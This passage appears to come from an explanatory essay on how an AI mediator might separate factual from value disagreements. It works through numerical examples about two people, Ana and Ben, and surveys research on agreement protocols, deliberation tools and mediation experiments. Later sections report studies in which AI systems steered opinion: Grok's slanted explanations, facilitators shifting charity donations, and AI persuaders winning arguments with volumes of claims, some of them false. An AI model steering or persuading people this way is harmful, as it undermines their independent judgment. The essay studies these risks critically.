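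Some of the gain may have come from helping groups reach a joint decision, as well as from better sharing. When the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without help. When it messaged each member privately, they revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet these groups did just as well. Both versions also made unanimous votes much more common, and a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous.

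### Asking about the risk and the loss separately

If Ana and Ben still disagree, the AI asks each of them how likely they think failure is. Few people could put a number on L, so it also asks for the highest chance of failure they would accept for the action's benefits. Ana's limit is 9.1%. The table shows three positions that would explain Ben's refusal.

| Ben's estimate of the risk | His L | Highest risk he would accept | True risks at which he and Ana would still disagree |
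|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 9.1% | None |
| 5% | 250 | 3.8% | 3.8% to 9.1% |
| 8% | 150 | 6.25% | 6.25% to 9.1% |

If Ben's limit is the same as Ana's, learning the true risk would end the dispute, whatever it is. If his limit is 3.8%, they would both approve if the true risk were 2% and both refuse if it were 12%. At 5% they would still disagree, and the AI would have to look for a compromise.

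In the last row, Ben differs from Ana in both his beliefs and his values. He would approve if he learned that the risk was 5% but not if it was 7%. In such a dispute, the AI only has to find out whether the true risk is likely to lie between the two limits. It doesn't have to decide whether the dispute is about facts or values.

Ben may reply that he would not accept even a tiny risk. His objection is then probably not about the chance of failure, so the AI should ask what else he thinks is wrong with the action. He might think it breaks a promise, for example.

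### Asking what would change their minds

Another run of the test can end the dispute without revealing its cause, if Ana and Ben both say they would trust the result. If the alarm stays silent, Ben will approve, whether he started at 20% or at 5% with an L of 250. If it sounds, both will refuse in either case.

A weaker test may reveal the cause without ending the dispute. Suppose the alarm sounds for 60% of the actions that would fail and 40% of those that would work, and this time it is silent. If Ben first put the risk of failure at 20%, he now puts it at 14% and still refuses. If he started at 5% with an L of 250, he now puts it at 3.4%, just below his limit, and approves. If the people are close enough to agreement, evidence about the risk can settle a dispute over values sooner than one over priors.

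Language models can help find the questions worth testing. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) describes a method in which a model scripts a debate between two forecasters who gave different probabilities, with each exchange more specific than the last. The model then lists the factual questions behind the disagreement, each with two contradictory answers. Ana and Ben would have to check such a list, because the model may give the scripted Ben reasons that the real Ben doesn't have. The method looks only for factual questions, while *TruthSplit* (2026) describes a tool that also looks for conflicts of value and differences in definitions, assumptions and priorities. But the tool's "assumptions" can be either empirical or normative, so a dispute in that category could still be about facts or values.

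### Finding an action that both would accept

Suppose no further test is available, but the AI could try the action on a smaller scale, with 40% of the gain and 10% of the loss. The trial is worth +3.3 to Ana. It is worth +1.2 to Ben if he thinks the risk is 20%, and +2.55 if he thinks the risk is 5% but sets L at 250. Both would agree to the trial in either case, so the AI would not need to know why Ben refused the full version.

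Ana could also promise Ben compensation if the full action fails. Suppose the compensation would be worth 70 to him and cost her 70. By her estimate of the risk, the promise has an expected cost of 3.5, which leaves the action worth +1 to her. For Ben, the promise raises the action's value to +2 if he thinks the risk is 20%, or to +0.5 if his L is 250. The promise is a bet if their priors differ and insurance if their values differ, but they can agree to it without knowing which. It would not help if nothing could compensate Ben for a failure.

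There is some evidence that AI mediators are good at suggesting such trades. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 people each played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. A language model played the buyer, who claimed to have received the wrong jersey, while the seller claimed that the buyer had misread the listing. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among a refund, the two sides' hostile reviews and an apology to show how much each mattered to them. The mediators could see both sides' points.

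AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities, compared with 7% for inexperienced human mediators. One suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides post neutral updates, which would end the dispute without establishing who was right about the listing. However, 47% of disputes with an AI mediator ended without a deal, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

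When the sellers restated their priorities afterwards, their new answers correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58). An AI should therefore ask people more than once what they value before relying on their answers.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Ben may be unable to share the evidence behind his 20% because it comes from years of cases he can't list. He can still tell Ana the number, and if they share a prior, Aumann's theorem suggests that exchanging numbers could be enough for them to agree. Aaronson proved the limit mentioned earlier, about 1/(δ × ε²) messages, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). If Ana and Ben want a 90% chance of coming within 0.1 of each other, δ and ε are both 0.1 and the limit is 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. Each message can be as short as two bits.

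Working out what to say is much harder. Aaronson gives a method for people with limited computing power, but the number of steps grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ × ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion in this example. Aaronson accepts that the method is not practical.

An AI could also use a prediction of the theory. Suppose Ana says 5% and Ben then says 20%. If they share a prior, Ben should expect Ana's new estimate to be 20% on average. Most people would expect her to move only a little. If Ben expects that too, he doubts that they share a prior or that Ana will respond rationally, and more rounds of numbers may not help.

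*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition called conversation calibration. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the chance that each of many actions will fail, and later see the outcomes. Ben meets the condition if about 20% of the actions fail among those where he says 20% just after Ana says 5%, and the same holds for every other pair of numbers. If both meet it, they need no more rounds to agree than in Aaronson's result, in all but a fraction δ of cases. Their final estimates are also more accurate overall than their first ones.

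People can check this condition against a record, which they can't do with a shared prior. Collina and colleagues also show how to make any predictive model satisfy it. In a larger group, one central participant must meet the condition with everyone else, but the others need to meet it only with that participant. A mediating AI could take the central role. But the method needs many cases with known outcomes, so it suits a doctor working with a diagnostic model much better than people arguing about a catastrophe that has never happened.

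Collina and colleagues also consider people who say only which action they think is best. They then need at most about 1/(δ × ε) rounds to agree, or 100 instead of 1,000. However, everyone must judge the actions by the same utility function, so this does not help if Ben's L is 250 and Ana's is 100. The action they agree on may also be a poor one. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that its value can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

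*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on intrinsic barriers, studies humans and AI systems that start with different priors. For two participants and one question, the number of messages grows with D + 1/(δ² × ε²), where D is the number of possible states. If an action depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion. In the proof, the participants use messages to rule out states until their beliefs fit some common prior, which they then adopt.

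The proof assumes that as long as two people disagree, their messages will keep ruling out possibilities for at least one of them. This seems unlikely to hold for people like Lipman's pair, who have different priors and no private information, because each can predict everything the other will say.

| Result | Common prior? | Other main requirement | Messages or rounds, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
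| Aaronson | Yes | Honest Bayesian updating | 1/(δ × ε²) |
| Collina and colleagues, estimates | No | Calibration over many cases | 1/(δ × ε²) |
| Collina and colleagues, actions | No | Calibration and a shared utility function | 1/(δ × ε) |
| Nayebi | Not at the start | Messages that keep ruling out states | D + 1/(δ² × ε²) |

### What people change when an AI mediates

Much of the recent work on AI mediation builds on the Habermas Machine, which researchers introduced in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the statement that wins this simulated election, and the system revises it.

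According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the original study involved 5,734 people in the UK. They endorsed the AI's statements more than statements by human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards.

Endorsing a statement may not require anyone to change their mind. Ana and Ben could both endorse "The AI should act only when the risk is acceptably low" and still disagree about every action. The groups' positions moved closer together, so the effect probably went beyond wording. But a position on the voting age depends on both beliefs and values, and a shift in the position does not show which of the two changed. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that their design deliberately set aside the factual quality of people's opinions.

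A later experiment used a question that depends more on values. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, although people preferred having one. This contrasts with the hiring experiment, where people shared a goal but lacked each other's facts. The difference could be because AI helps more with missing information than with conflicting values. But the experiments differed in other ways too, and choosing between charities also depends on beliefs about which ones work.

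People sometimes change their minds without new facts or better arguments. In the *Beyond argumentation* experiment, people moderated their positions on political issues after Socratic dialogues with an AI. The transcripts suggest that they did so because they gave more thought to other perspectives, and that their arguments did not improve. The effects had only partly lasted a month later.

To find out what changed, researchers could ask people before and after mediation how likely they think each outcome is and, separately, how much it matters to them. None of these studies appears to have done so. The distinction will matter more if AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which *Habermolt* (2026) proposes so that people don't have to read and write everything themselves. A representative that knew only which actions Ben had refused could not tell the others whether he thought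 failure was likely or thought it would be especially bad.

### When the AI imposes its own prior

If the AI tells Ben that the risk is 5%, it may be passing on evidence or just its own prior. It is less likely to pass on its prior if it tells him how strong the evidence is and lets him draw the conclusion. For example, if Ben learns that an alarm is 4.75 times as likely before a failure as otherwise, he can combine that with any prior, whereas a 20% risk of failure after an alarm already includes somebody's prior. Even the 4.75 depends on a view of how the test works, so the AI should also show how its past forecasts turned out.

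Ben may also know something the AI doesn't. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) argues that disagreement can improve judgment on factual questions as well as moral ones, and that averaging or majority voting can discard the views of the best-informed people. It recommends that people share their reasons as well as their conclusions.

An AI can favour one side even if it only provides background. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports an audit of a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of the instructions X gave the model. Parisi and colleagues found that their facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points.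 People reported more trust in the process under the conditions where this happened, so their trust is not evidence that a mediator is neutral.

Developers' published rules can limit such influence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, OpenAI embraced intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. That is a good reason for a mediator to let both Ana and Ben make their case. But an AI that follows this principle could still not know whether to correct Ben's 20%, because that depends on how good the evidence is.

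### When persuasion looks like shared evidence

Suppose Ben talks to the AI for 15 minutes and lowers his estimate from 20% to 5%. He may have changed his mind because the AI was very persuasive, not because he had lacked information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. On political questions, AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, on a 100-point scale.

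The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. People could rarely tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their conversation partner had lied or made things up.

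When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was only as persuasive as coached debaters. As a precaution, a mediator could accept a similar limit, which would also give Ben time to check what it said. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers evidence that a brief warning also helps.

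The AI could also have a second system argue that the risk is high. If Ben goes straight back to 20%, his earlier change was not a settled judgment about the evidence. It would also be sensible to ask him again later, at least before an irreversible action. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

### When people misreport their beliefs or values

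People who know how the AI uses their answers may misreport them. Suppose Ben agrees that the risk is 5% but has an L of 250, and the AI averages the parties' beliefs and values. If he is honest, the average L is 175, the action scores +0.75 and the AI goes ahead. If he presents his values as a belief about the facts by saying that the risk is 20%, the average risk becomes 12.5%, the action scores about −13 and the AI does not go ahead, which is what he wanted.

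An AI that corrects beliefs but respects values tempts people to misreport their values instead. Suppose Ben sincerely puts the risk at 20% and L at 100, but the AI is sure that the risk is 5% and uses that figure. Ben can still stop the action by claiming an L above 280, which would raise the average above 190.

The AI can discourage both kinds of misreporting. A record of forecasts will eventually expose someone who keeps saying 20% about actions that fail 5% of the time, though it won't help with a single decision. The points in Hale and Gratch's experiment make it harder to exaggerate values, because a seller who gives more points to the refund has fewer left for the reviews. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, partly because people can overstate how strongly they feel. But rankings also hide real differences in strength, such as between an L of 100 and an L of 250.

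### Which default costs least

Sometimes the AI must act before it knows why Ben refused. It could treat the dispute as factual and act on its own 5% estimate of the risk. It could treat it as a matter of values and let Ben's refusal stand. Or it could leave the question undecided and look for a test or a trial. The table shows the results of each option for Ana and then Ben, calculated from the true risk and each person's own values. It leaves out the downsides of the test and of any delay.

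| What the AI does | Risk is 5%, Ben overestimates it | Risk is 5%, Ben's L is 250 | Risk is 20%, Ben is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its own estimate | +4.5, +4.5 | +4.5, −3 | −12, −12 |
| Lets the refusal stand | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Runs the original test, acts if it is silent | +7.35, +7.35 | +7.35, +6.98 | +5.4, +5.4 |
| Runs the smaller trial | +3.3, +3.3 | +3.3, +2.55 | +1.2, +1.2 |

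Treating the dispute as factual does the most harm when the AI is wrong about the facts. Even if the AI knew that Ben's L was 100, acting on its own estimate would be worthwhile only if it was at least 73% sure that the risk was 5% rather than 20%. Letting the refusal stand avoids this harm but gives up the gain if Ben has misread a report. It can also leave the AI with a false record of his values.

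The test does best in every column because it prevents most of the failures as well as ending the dispute. By Ana's own estimate, it stops being worthwhile if it costs her more than 2.85. Without a test or a trial, an undecided AI will usually not take the action, just as if it had attributed Ben's refusal to his values. But it should record that it doesn't know why he refused, so that it can ask him next time.

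The best default also depends on the subject. If the AI can see that the cinema is closed, it should say so, because treating the question as undecided would waste people's time. In public arguments about AI, Koçak and colleagues found that values were never the largest source of disagreement, which is a reason to look for factual differences first. By contrast, *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that in value-laden tasks such as content moderation, disagreement may be a stable feature of the case. It proposes using the pattern of disagreement between AI agents to choose between deciding the case, inquiring further and escalating it.

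Waiting can also favor one side. If Ben wants to stop the action, he benefits as long as the cause of the dispute remains unclear, so he may have little reason to answer the AI's questions. In an emergency, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice. Ana and Ben should therefore agree in advance how long the AI may spend looking for the cause of a dispute, and who will make the decision if it hasn't found one by then.
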